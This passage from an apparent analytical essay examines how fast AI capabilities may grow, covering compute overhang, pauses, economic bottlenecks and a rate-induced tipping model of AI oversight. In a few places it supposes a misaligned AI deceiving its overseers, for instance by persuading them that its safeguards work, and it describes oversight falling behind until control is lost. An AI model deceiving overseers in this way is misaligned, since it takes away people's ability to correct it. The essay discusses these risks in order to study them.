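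Commenters also doubted that the company was following its own argument. One pointed out that Altman was later raising money to manufacture AI chips, which is odd if he was worried about a surplus of them. Another thought that releasing ChatGPT had intensified the race and made coordination harder. These are good reasons to suspect the company's motives, but they don't settle whether the argument was right. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis. Its *AI progress and recommendations* treats it as an open question whether the whole field should slow down as it nears AI capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

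There is also no longer a large stock of idle chips that could be put to use. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how the AI industry grew by taking over factories that had made chips for video games and other uses. By the spring of 2026, demand exceeded supply by so much that rental prices for four-year-old chips were rising.

A developer could still take chips away from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had acquired all of the world's AI computing power, its supply would have grown seven- to tenfold, or at most one order of magnitude. Davidson estimated that developers have to cross a gap of about four orders of magnitude during takeoff.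 Suddenly acquiring more chips could therefore shorten takeoff, but it would close only part of that gap.

### Forethought's case that later means slower

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts the opposite correlation, partly because of the order in which AI is likely to automate different kinds of research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs or chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first, and that loop also has the shortest delays, since it only requires training a new model. Chip production will probably come last and has the longest delays, because it requires new factories. An early takeoff would therefore rely mostly on the software loop, which is the fastest. If software improvements alone aren't enough, takeoff has to wait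 for the slower loops, so it comes later and is more gradual.

Forethought's other reason is more general. If each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, developers take longer both to reach AGI and to go beyond it.

Trends in computing power give this some support. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to complete, and that investors facing uncertain returns will want to see results before funding the next one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives that time horizons grow in proportion to the growth of compute if AI can't set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. Under OpenAI's compute projection, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability would then arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Such a slowdown would both delay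 that level of capability and make capability grow more gradually. It was not yet visible in spring 2026, when Second Thoughts put the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months.

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model shows the same correlation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a large set of simulations with different assumptions. In 17% of them, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to software research takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before, even if AI improves only at choosing and interpreting experiments. The share rises to 35% among simulations in which superhuman AI programmers arrive in 2027. This is partly because some assumptions make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone. But the forecasters also built in a correlation between how quickly AI gets better at programming and how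 quickly it gets better at research judgement, so the result partly reflects that assumption.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, doubted the correlation for a reason close to Altman's. He argued that by the time of a late takeoff, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated, and the first methods to reach the relevant level will probably use it wastefully. Takeoff could then be extremely fast, because many easy efficiency gains would remain.

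### How both correlations can be true

Davidson's model shows both correlations. The easier AGI is to develop, the sooner it arrives and the faster takeoff goes. But for a given difficulty, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner because AI starts helping earlier, as Raemon argued. In the model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose developers gain one order of magnitude of effective compute per year before takeoff, and two per year once takeoff starts and AI is helping them.

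| Case | Orders of magnitude to AGI | Part crossed during takeoff | Time until AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 2 | 5 years | 1 year |
| AI helps earlier | 6 | 4 | 4 years | 2 years |
| AGI is harder | 12 | 4 | 10 years | 2 years |

In the second case, AGI comes sooner than in the first and takeoff is slower, as Altman hoped. In the third, AGI comes later than in the first and takeoff is also slower, as Forethought expects.

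Forethought's correlation is mostly about what a forecaster could infer from a late date. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2035, it was probably hard to build, and further progress is probably hard too. Altman's correlation was about what developers could cause by moving faster. Companies can change how much they invest but not how hard AGI is to build. So a government that postpones AGI by law gains the extra years, but it shouldn't count on the slow takeoff that would have come with a naturally late arrival.

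Even with difficulty fixed, it isn't clear that moving faster helps. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, the answer depends on whether investment reaches its ceiling before takeoff begins. If it does, which is more likely on long timelines, investing more in the earlier years doesn't change the top speed of takeoff. If it doesn't, as on short timelines, more investment makes takeoff significantly faster, because developers have more resources when AI starts improving itself. The short-timelines result is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's argument. The largest overhang in this model is undiscovered gains in software efficiency, which buying chips early does not use up.

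Altman's case therefore depends on three conditions. Hardware must accumulate during a delay, early spending must use up more of that hardware than it adds, and AI must help research enough before takeoff to make progress more gradual without making the last stages faster. The third condition looks doubtful even by OpenAI's own account, since Altman expected the last stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly.

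### Pausing and restarting

A pause is the clearest example of deliberate delay. In the starting case, suppose a law stops developers from training more powerful AI for three years while hardware keeps improving by half an order of magnitude a year. When the law lapses, developers have 1.5 orders of magnitude of hardware improvement that they have not yet used.

If the pause began long before takeoff, they use up this stock before takeoff starts, and takeoff still lasts a year. If it began just as takeoff was starting, they cross 1.5 of the remaining two orders of magnitude almost at once and the last half order in three months. Growth after the restart is much steeper than it would have been without the pause, but the time from the start of takeoff to AGI is three years and three months instead of one year. This gives more time to legislators and researchers who have a long sequence of steps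 to get through, but less to researchers who need to experiment on systems partway through takeoff.

The example assumes that developers catch up fully. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts this with a world in which progress resumes at its old rate, so that a three-year pause delays later advances by three years. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two. Developers learn from practice, and a training run of 10^28 operations goes better if they did one of 10^27 the year before. They also lose revenue, investment and talented staff during a pause. Progress restarts steeply only if the policy ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. If officials lift the limit gradually, the surge is much smaller.

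There is little historical evidence of surges like this. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by catch-up growth. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very rapid gains followed, but the record did not quite return to its old trend.

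A reader of Heninger's post suggested looking at warships, which the great powers limited by treaty between the world wars and then built in huge numbers. Heninger found a possible surge for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers, and the data seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. The war was also an obvious cause of the American fleet's growth, apart from any pent-up technology.

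This is useful evidence against treating a surge as the default, but important technologies are so rarely paused from outside that few cases could have shown one. AI may also be unusual. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog argued that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's partial answer was that AI companies are among the main buyers of chips, so a pause in AI would slow progress in chips as well. That answer is stronger now that AI takes up so much of the chip industry. It is weaker for a pause that stops only the training of new models, because companies would keep buying chips to run the old ones.

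In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof warns that nobody knows exactly when the critical period will come. A pause that ends before the period begins may not lengthen it, and may even shorten it, so felipecalerof prefers limits that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more.

### Which arrival date to prepare for

If both the timing and the rate of AI capability growth are uncertain, people who want to reduce the risk have to decide which possible future to focus on. Forethought compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much difference a given effort would make in each, which it calls *leverage*.

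The later dates allow more preparation. The effective altruism movement, which includes many people who work on AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If its resources kept growing at that rate, they would be two to six times as large after eight more years. People would also know more, and governments would have had longer to notice the problem. Forethought therefore thinks that an AI takeover is less likely on later timelines. Each person's contribution would also matter less, since others would be more likely to have dealt with the risk already.

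Waiting has downsides too. The world would spend more years with AI that can help someone design a pandemic but can't yet protect against one. Today's methods might also be unusually safe because they start from human writing, and a later AGI might be built with other methods. Forethought also worries that waiting would make China more likely to lead in AI, which it thinks would make an extreme concentration of power more likely.

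Two of its researchers estimated how good the future would be in each world if AI did not take over. Both rated the 2035 world highest, at roughly 30% to 50% better than 2027 and 55% to 90% better than 2045. One of them estimated that the risk of a coup, if the United States dominates, falls from 22% in the 2027 world to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, but that the chance of China gaining a decisive lead rises from 10% to 30% and then 50%. These changes nearly offset each other, so this researcher's overall chance of avoiding an extreme concentration of power is similar in all three worlds, at 76%, 80% and 75%.

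The researchers call many of their inputs guesses, and they admit that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their practical advice depends less on the exact figures. They advise people who already know the field and can start reducing takeover risk now to concentrate on the early scenario, where little time remains and few others can help. They advise funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because it takes years to turn large sums of money into trained researchers and working organisations.

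## The case that real-world bottlenecks will keep change gradual

Even if AI capabilities grow steeply, their effects on the world may grow gradually, because developers have to turn new capabilities into products, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. If those steps take decades, neither when a capability arrives nor how fast it improves in the laboratory shows how quickly society will have to adapt.

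### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that each stage of this process has its own limits on speed. *Invention* produces better AI methods, *innovation* turns those methods into products, and *adoption* and *diffusion* spread the products through the economy.

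In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. People therefore shouldn't adopt their view because a model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society can worry less about how fast developers improve it and focus on how people use it.

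They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this doesn't show how much they use it or what for. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

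The first of these examples also shows that a barrier can be removed quickly. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT switch to them automatically. Other barriers are harder to remove because many people have to act together. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

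The need for real-world data may also slow the development of some products. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars, which need data from failures on real roads to improve. Developers have to wait for that data, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

### The slowest step

The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion, though he is optimistic about the technology itself. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he argues that if AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the limit would become how fast regulators approve them.

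The arithmetic is general. If AI speeds up a fraction *a* of a process by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve. Making discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 7.3. Any further progress by AI at discovery can save at most another 0.3 years, because testing and approval still take seven.

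Cowen sees the same pattern across the economy. Sectors that become more productive tend to shrink as a share of the economy, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Suppose AI raises productivity by 10% a year in sectors that make up a fifth of the economy, while the rest improves by 1%. Overall growth is 2.8%. If the fast sectors get so cheap that they shrink to a tenth of the economy, growth falls to 1.9%, even though AI still raises their productivity by 10% a year. Cowen adds that in some kinds of teamwork the weakest member sets the pace, and that the human will soon be that member.

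Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point, from about 2% to 2.5%, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), which describes one of his talks. The economy would then double in 28 years instead of 35. By contrast, even Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes a doubling in four years.

Cowen's case rests partly on history. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and North American growth has rarely been far from 2% a year since 1600. Cowen admits he cannot satisfactorily explain why growth has been so steady, so it is hard to know whether AI could change that.

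People can also speed up the slow steps. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, but treat this as the start of the analysis and ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation and how regulators might change. In the invented example, halving the seven years of testing as well would bring the total down to 3.8 years. That would be very good for patients, and benefits like this give people strong reasons to remove the bottlenecks that are expected to keep change gradual.

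### How much intelligence speeds up discovery

Physical experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to examine how much a more intelligent researcher would gain if every test still took a fixed time.

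In the simulation, an agent has a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. Some tests lead to an improvement and may open up further hypotheses, while the others waste time. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. If a fraction *r* of the pool is productive, the chance that the next test succeeds is

β + (1 − β)r

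Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one. For a given pool, the second agent is therefore faster by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1r) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9r)

The factor is 1 if every hypothesis is productive, because even a random choice succeeds. It is about 1.7 if half are productive and 6.2 if one in twenty is. It cannot exceed 9, the ratio of the two values of β.

The table gives the average time each agent took to find every improvement open to it.

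| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
| Digital research | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital research with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical research | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

The first two scenarios differ only in how many useless hypotheses the agents face. In both, the agents already know 70% of what there is to find, and each test takes one unit of time. "Connecting the dots" adds no useless hypotheses, while "Disaster waiting to happen" adds three for every real one. The benefit of superintelligence rises from 1.8 times to 7.5 times because the regular agent wastes so much time on the useless hypotheses. The superintelligent agent itself takes slightly longer than in the first scenario.

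Luuk thinks people who expect a very fast takeoff face a dilemma. Intelligence makes a big difference only on problems with many bad ideas to avoid, and in the physical sciences, those problems also require slow experiments to tell good ideas from bad. Progress can therefore remain slow even after a large speed-up.

The second half of that argument is an assumption about physical science, not a result of the simulation. Tests take equally long in the two contrasting scenarios, and Luuk set them to be 100 times longer in the physical one. In digital research, such as looking for software vulnerabilities, tests can be quick even when the pool is full of bad ideas. Luuk acknowledges this exception, and in the simulation the superintelligent agent finishes digital research in 10.5 units.

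Luuk also counts a takeoff as "fast" only if it takes between minutes and a couple of weeks. A speed-up of 8.9 times would compress ten years of physical research into thirteen and a half months, which is too slow for a takeoff over a weekend but still faster than most legislatures act. The simulation also holds the time per test constant, although better instruments could shorten later experiments. Luuk's argument is reasonable as a response to the most extreme forecasts, but it is weak evidence that change will be gradual.

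The simulation has a more practical result for digital research, where people can add delays that don't occur naturally. Luuk placed ten mandatory approvals, each taking 20 times as long as an ordinary test, before the hypotheses that unlock the most others. The superintelligent agent then took 4.9 times as long as before, and the regular agent took 1.6 times as long. Luuk warns that companies have a commercial incentive to gradually weaken such approvals.

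### The economic evidence so far

If AI were already transforming the economy, the change should show up in output and employment. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026) discusses the writer Derek Thompson's reading of the economic data. Output growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson concluded that the economy so far looked as it would if AI were a "normal" general-purpose technology.

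Software is a useful early case because AI became good at programming before it became good at most other work. Narayanan observes that many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They ship software moderately faster, but they still need human engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect all this, but it does little to rule out the alternatives. Suppose AI doubled the speed of tasks that take up 5% of all working time. By the formula above, total output per hour would rise by about 2.6%. Spread over five years, that is half a percentage point a year, which statisticians could hardly tell apart from ordinary variation. Like the growth of the AI sector in the earlier example, the change would be hard to see in the national total.

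### Danger before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo objects more fundamentally to measuring takeoff by economic output. He argues that the date that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could come years before output accelerates, because gaining political or military power may require different skills from transforming an economy, and those skills may take less time to use. For example, a misaligned AI system might only have to persuade the people in charge that its safeguards work.

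Kokotajlo offers a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Someone watching output alone would have missed a huge shift in power. Kokotajlo warns against leaning too heavily on the analogy and accepts that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. He claims only that the timing of one is loosely connected to the timing of the other, which seems right.

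The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread. If advanced AI can itself adapt organisations to use it, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast it will spread, because electricity could not redesign a factory. But AI can't adapt a regulator or a court unless people give it the authority.

### Who sees the warning

Slow adoption does not necessarily lengthen the response window. On the steep trajectories described earlier, AI goes from the warning level to the dangerous level in six months. If each capability then takes five years to affect the world, governments that act on what AI can do in the laboratory have five and a half years before the danger materialises. Governments that wait for visible effects have only six months, because the warning is also delayed by five years.

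Slow adoption therefore helps people who can see inside the laboratories, but outsiders see little. Sarma and colleagues judge that outside estimates of how far AI has automated AI research would be far less reliable than monitoring within the companies. Even invited evaluators can't publish everything they see. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence on the grounds that it might help competitors. If AI changes little in daily life while it is speeding up research inside the companies, voters and legislators will also have less reason to ask about that research.

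### Harms that need little adoption

A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in their May 2026 essay. Their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. They favour *resilience*, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on restricted access to AI.

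The bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI also slow efforts to build resilience against its misuse. A hospital has to buy better security, install it and train its staff, while an attacker only needs access to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan partly recognise this when they blame sclerosis in the US government for its reluctance to invest in resilience. Slow institutions may protect workers from sudden change, but they make rapid capability growth more dangerous when the harm comes from attacks like this.

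Recursive self-improvement is another limit to the argument, so what happens inside AI laboratories matters on this view too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that their reasoning would hold even if AI improved itself, because a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan states this condition up front, calling the framework correct unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan has also suggested that human control could break down if the self-improvement loop ran with no people in it, and that such a loop is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power.

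### Evidence for and against

The bottleneck view would gain support if AI capabilities grew rapidly for several more years while the economy grew at only 2% to 2.5%. It would also gain support if clinical trials and reorganisations still took as long as they do now, even where AI did most of the preparatory work. Productivity growth well above its historical range in hospitals, construction and government, as well as in software, would count against the view. So would new firms built around AI displacing established ones within a year or two, because the economy could then change without waiting for old organisations to adapt.

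Rising user numbers and benchmark scores are weak evidence for either side, since both expect them. A devastating AI-assisted cyberattack would show that slow economic change does not protect against that kind of harm, but it would not refute the claim that economic change will be slow.

The productivity evidence will probably come late, because businesses have to change how they work first. Earlier signs would include how many working hours people spend using AI, which tasks they trust it with, and whether the slow stages of drug development are getting shorter. Kapoor and colleagues have founded STABL, a research organisation that plans to study the pace of diffusion, the bottlenecks that limit it, and progress towards recursive self-improvement.

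## Whether there is a critical speed of change

In the arguments so far, each increase in the growth rate makes AI somewhat harder to control, because safeguards fall further behind or a head start runs out sooner. A stronger claim is that there is a *critical rate* above which oversight collapses, even though it keeps up at rates just below. If that were true, a modest slowdown or acceleration could determine whether disaster occurs.

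The mathematics comes mostly from climate science, where researchers call this *rate-induced tipping*. A system tips this way when its surroundings change too fast for it to follow, though it could have adapted to the same change at a slower pace.

### Three kinds of tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes rate-induced tipping from tipping caused by a fixed threshold or by noise. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) uses the picture of a ball resting in a valley beside a hill, which makes the differences clear.

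In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, conditions reach a critical level at which the valley disappears, and the ball rolls away however slowly conditions changed. In *noise-induced tipping*, the valley remains, but random jolts knock the ball over the hilltop. In rate-induced tipping, the valley and the hill keep their shape and move sideways together. The ball stays near the bottom of the valley if they move slowly, but if they move too fast, the hilltop passes beneath the ball, which rolls down the far side.

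The difference between a capability threshold and a critical rate matters for policy. If AI becomes uncontrollable at a certain level of capability, slower growth only delays the disaster, though people may use the delay to prepare. If the danger comes from the rate, slower growth could prevent it, even if AI eventually becomes just as capable.

Rate-induced tipping also requires a large enough change. If the hilltop never moves past the ball's starting position, even an instant shift leaves the ball on the safe side, and it rolls back into the valley. This is guaranteed only in systems with a single variable. *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (Kiers and Jones, 2018) gives an example with two variables that meets the same condition and tips anyway.

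### Peat and a football match

Microbes in peat give off heat as they break down plant matter, and they work faster as the soil warms. Normally the heat escapes into the cooler air. *Excitability in ramped systems* (Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues, 2010) models what happens when the air gets warmer.

At any fixed air temperature, the model has exactly one resting state, and it is stable. Microbes work faster in warmer soil, but warmer soil holds less carbon at rest, so they produce the same total heat. With the paper's figures, the soil settles about 8°C above the air temperature in any climate. If the air warms slowly, the microbes use up the surplus carbon as it warms. If the air warms by more than about 0.08°C a year, the soil becomes hot while it still holds as much carbon as it would in a colder climate. The microbes then produce heat faster than the soil can lose it, which makes them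 work faster still. Researchers call this runaway the "compost-bomb instability".

O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, made the model more realistic by letting the microbes die when the soil gets too hot. Using air temperatures based on Siberian weather records, they found that a single summer heatwave could set off the runaway. The soil then stayed hot for more than a decade, lost most of its carbon and took over a century to recover. They propose this as a main cause of "zombie fires", which smoulder under peat through the winter and return in spring, and are usually attributed to surface wildfires. Their model has a narrow range of critical rates instead of a single one.

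The review by Ritchie and colleagues describes how England came close to a blackout after a football semi-final in 1990. The operators of the national grid had prepared for high demand once the match ended, but they had not planned for extra time and penalties. When the match finished, demand rose too quickly for them to react. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the limiting factor was the speed of the rise, not its peak. In their simplified model of a power grid, a slow rise in demand leaves the voltage stable, while a fast rise to the same level causes a blackout, even though demand never crosses the level at which the grid would fail however slowly demand rose.

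The peat result comes from a model, and the 1990 incident was a near miss that the review says was "arguably" rate-induced. These two examples show how the mechanism works, but not that it is common in human institutions.

### A follower that never tips

The simplest model of something trying to keep up is a *linear follower*. Let λ be the level that safeguards need to reach and x the level they have reached. If safeguards improve in proportion to how far behind they are,

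dx/dt = k(λ − x), with λ = rt

where r is the speed at which the target moves and k is how strongly the follower responds. Writing L for the lag, λ − x, gives

dL/dt = r − kL

The lag stops changing when it reaches r/k. If it is smaller than that, it grows, and if it is larger, it shrinks.

Suppose k is 0.5 per year. If the target rises by 10 points a year, the lag settles at 20 points, and if it rises by 20 points a year, the lag settles at 40. In both cases the follower ends up two years behind, because 1/k is two years. Faster growth doesn't lengthen this delay, but the target moves further during it. This system has no critical speed, because the follower can catch up from any lag once the target stops moving.

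There is a critical speed only if some lag is too large for people to tolerate. If the largest tolerable lag is 30 points, the speed has to stay below k × 30, or 15 points a year. Ashwin and colleagues call the largest tolerable lag the "tipping radius" and treat the model as invalid beyond it. This radius is an extra assumption that needs justification, because it doesn't follow from the equation.

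If capability grows exponentially, the picture changes less than one might expect. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, contrasts exponential capability growth with linear institutional oversight and calls the mismatch a "pacing problem". It sounds as if oversight must eventually collapse. But Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, show that a linear follower of an exponential target falls behind without limit and still never tips. If the target grows as e^(rt), the follower settles at a constant fraction of it,

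x/λ = k/(k + r)

With k at 1 per year, this fraction is about 46% if the target doubles every seven months and 30% if it doubles every three and a half months. The gap in points keeps doubling, but it is constant on a logarithmic scale. Whether safeguards are "falling further behind" can therefore depend on the scale, just as acceleration does, so a chart of two diverging curves isn't enough to show that there is a critical rate.

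### A follower that tips

For tipping, the follower's ability to catch up has to weaken when it falls too far behind. The standard example, which Ashwin and colleagues analyse, is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with dλ/dt = r

where μ is a positive constant. The signs are set up so that x must *fall* as λ rises.

If λ is constant, x has two resting points, where (x + λ)² = μ. The lower one, x = −λ − √μ, is stable. If x is slightly above it, the right-hand side is negative and x falls back. The upper one, x = −λ + √μ, is unstable. If x is above it, the right-hand side is positive and x grows without bound. The two points are 2√μ apart for every value of λ.

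When λ rises at speed r, both points move down at speed r. It is easier to see what happens from a viewpoint that moves with them. Let y = x + λ. Then dy/dt = dx/dt + dλ/dt, which gives

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

The follower can keep a constant distance from its moving target only if the right-hand side is zero for some y, which requires y² = μ − r. If r is less than μ, there are two solutions, and the lower one is stable. The follower then tracks the target with a lag of √μ − √(μ − r). When r reaches the critical rate, μ, the two solutions merge. When r is greater than μ, the right-hand side is always positive and y rises forever, so no starting position is safe.

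The table sets μ = 1 and starts the follower at its stable resting point.

| Speed r | Steady lag | Time until the hilltop passes the follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | Never |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Never |
| 1.01 | None | 29.4 |
| 1.1 | None | 8.0 |
| 2 | None | 1.6 |

At r = 0.9 the follower tracks its target indefinitely. At r = 1.1 the hilltop passes it after 8 time units, and its position in the equation goes to infinity after about 9. From any starting point, the escape takes less than π/√0.1, or about 10 units. A real system would not go to infinity. The equation describes only how the follower leaves the valley.

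It may help to write the same equation in terms of the lag L between the follower and its stable point. With μ = 1, the follower catches up at a speed of

2L − L² = L(2 − L)

The follower's catching-up speed is zero when there is no lag, peaks at 1 when the lag is 1, and falls back to zero when the lag is 2. At larger lags it is negative, so the follower moves away from its target. The critical rate is 1, the follower's top catching-up speed, because a target that moves faster than that will always outrun it.

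Someone who had observed only low speeds would overestimate the limit. When the lag L is small, the follower catches up at almost 2L, like a linear follower with k = 2. If they measured this and knew that the hilltop was 2 units away, they would put the safe limit at 4, but the true limit is 1. Ashwin and colleagues note that the linear estimate is too high for this reason.

The system is stable at every fixed value of λ, and the valley's depth and width stay the same. At r = 1.1, stopping λ at any time in the first 8 time units would let the follower return to rest, so a test of the halted system would reveal no problem. Measuring the lag as λ moves is more informative, but it can also mislead. Between times 2 and 6 the lag grows only from 0.77 to 1.23, so the system could easily appear to be settling down. This kind of tipping involves no loss of stability, so early-warning statistics based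 on such a loss may not detect it.

### How long a system can survive above the limit

A follower can still recover after growth exceeds a critical rate for a short time. In the example with r = 1.1, the follower recovers if growth stops before 8 units of time. If growth only slows, it must do so earlier for the follower to recover.

| New speed | Latest time to slow down |
|---|---|
| 0 (a complete stop) | 8.0 |
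| 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 |

At time 7, slowing to 0.9 no longer works, although 0.9 would have been safe from the start. The follower is now so far behind that it can only keep up with a speed below 0.8. Ashwin and colleagues give the general rule that, for a system starting with y between 0 and √μ, the critical rate is μ − y² instead of μ. If something like this were true of AI oversight, institutions already struggling would have a lower critical speed, and a late slowdown would have to be larger than an early one.

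Systems can also survive crossing a fixed threshold. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, found that a system avoids tipping if, approximately,

d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the furthest that conditions go beyond the threshold, t is how long they stay beyond it, and d depends on how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances near the threshold. An overshoot that lasts twice as long can therefore go only a quarter as far.

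They tested the rule on a simple model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. The region now reflects a share of about 0.47, and the threshold is about 0.53. The modelled monsoon survived an overshoot of 0.02 that lasted 11 time units, but not one of 0.03 that lasted 13.3.

The rule assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system and that the overshoot is small. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that larger overshoots follow a different law. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) extends the rule to systems that affect one another, which better describes companies, regulators and courts. But every version of the rule requires knowing where the threshold is and how fast the system recovers near it, and nobody knows either for AI oversight.

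Reversing quickly isn't always safe either. In their 2023 review, Ritchie and colleagues describe "return tipping", in which a system avoids a threshold but then tips because conditions move back too fast. Something similar might happen to an institution that depends on AI and suddenly loses it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of human dependence on AI, implies that a society which had fully handed a skill over to AI could not regain it through policy alone. A hospital whose doctors no longer read scans themselves would cope better with a gradual withdrawal of AI than with an overnight ban.

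### What would have to be true of AI oversight

One could apply this mathematics to AI by letting λ stand for the demands that AI capabilities place on oversight, and x for the demands that oversight can meet. A candidate for x is C_control, from the capability–control gap that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. The restoring force would be everything that makes oversight improve when it falls behind, such as new tests, more staff and better laws.

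A critical speed would also require a stable resting state, meaning that if AI stopped improving tomorrow, oversight would catch up and then stay adequate. This is plausible for ordinary product safety, but less so for AI that can deceive its overseers. If today's methods could never control a certain kind of AI, even with unlimited time, the threshold would be in capability, and no speed would be safe.

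The most important question is what happens to the restoring force as the lag grows. It could behave in at least three ways.

| Speed of catching up as the lag grows | If AI capabilities grow very fast | If growth then stops |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising in proportion | The lag settles at a high level | Oversight recovers |
| Levels off at a maximum | The lag grows for as long as growth continues | Oversight recovers |
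| Rises, then falls below zero | The lag grows and then runs away | Oversight recovers only if growth stops in time |

Only the last row is rate-induced tipping. The middle row, which includes the head-start model used earlier, has a maximum sustainable speed, but exceeding it does gradual damage that people can undo. Evidence that institutions have limited capacity therefore supports a maximum sustainable speed, but not a tipping point.

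Overloaded reviewers could produce the last row. Consider a hypothetical team that checks the work of AI systems and also improves the checks. As the lag L grows, the team finds more problems to fix, so with all its time available it would improve the checks at a speed of 2L. But it also has more emergencies, and each unit of lag takes up half of its time. The actual speed of improvement is

2L × (1 − L/2) = 2L − L²

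which is the curve from the tipping example. At a lag of 1, the team spends half its time on emergencies and improves its checks as fast as it ever will. At a lag of 2, it has no time left for improvement.

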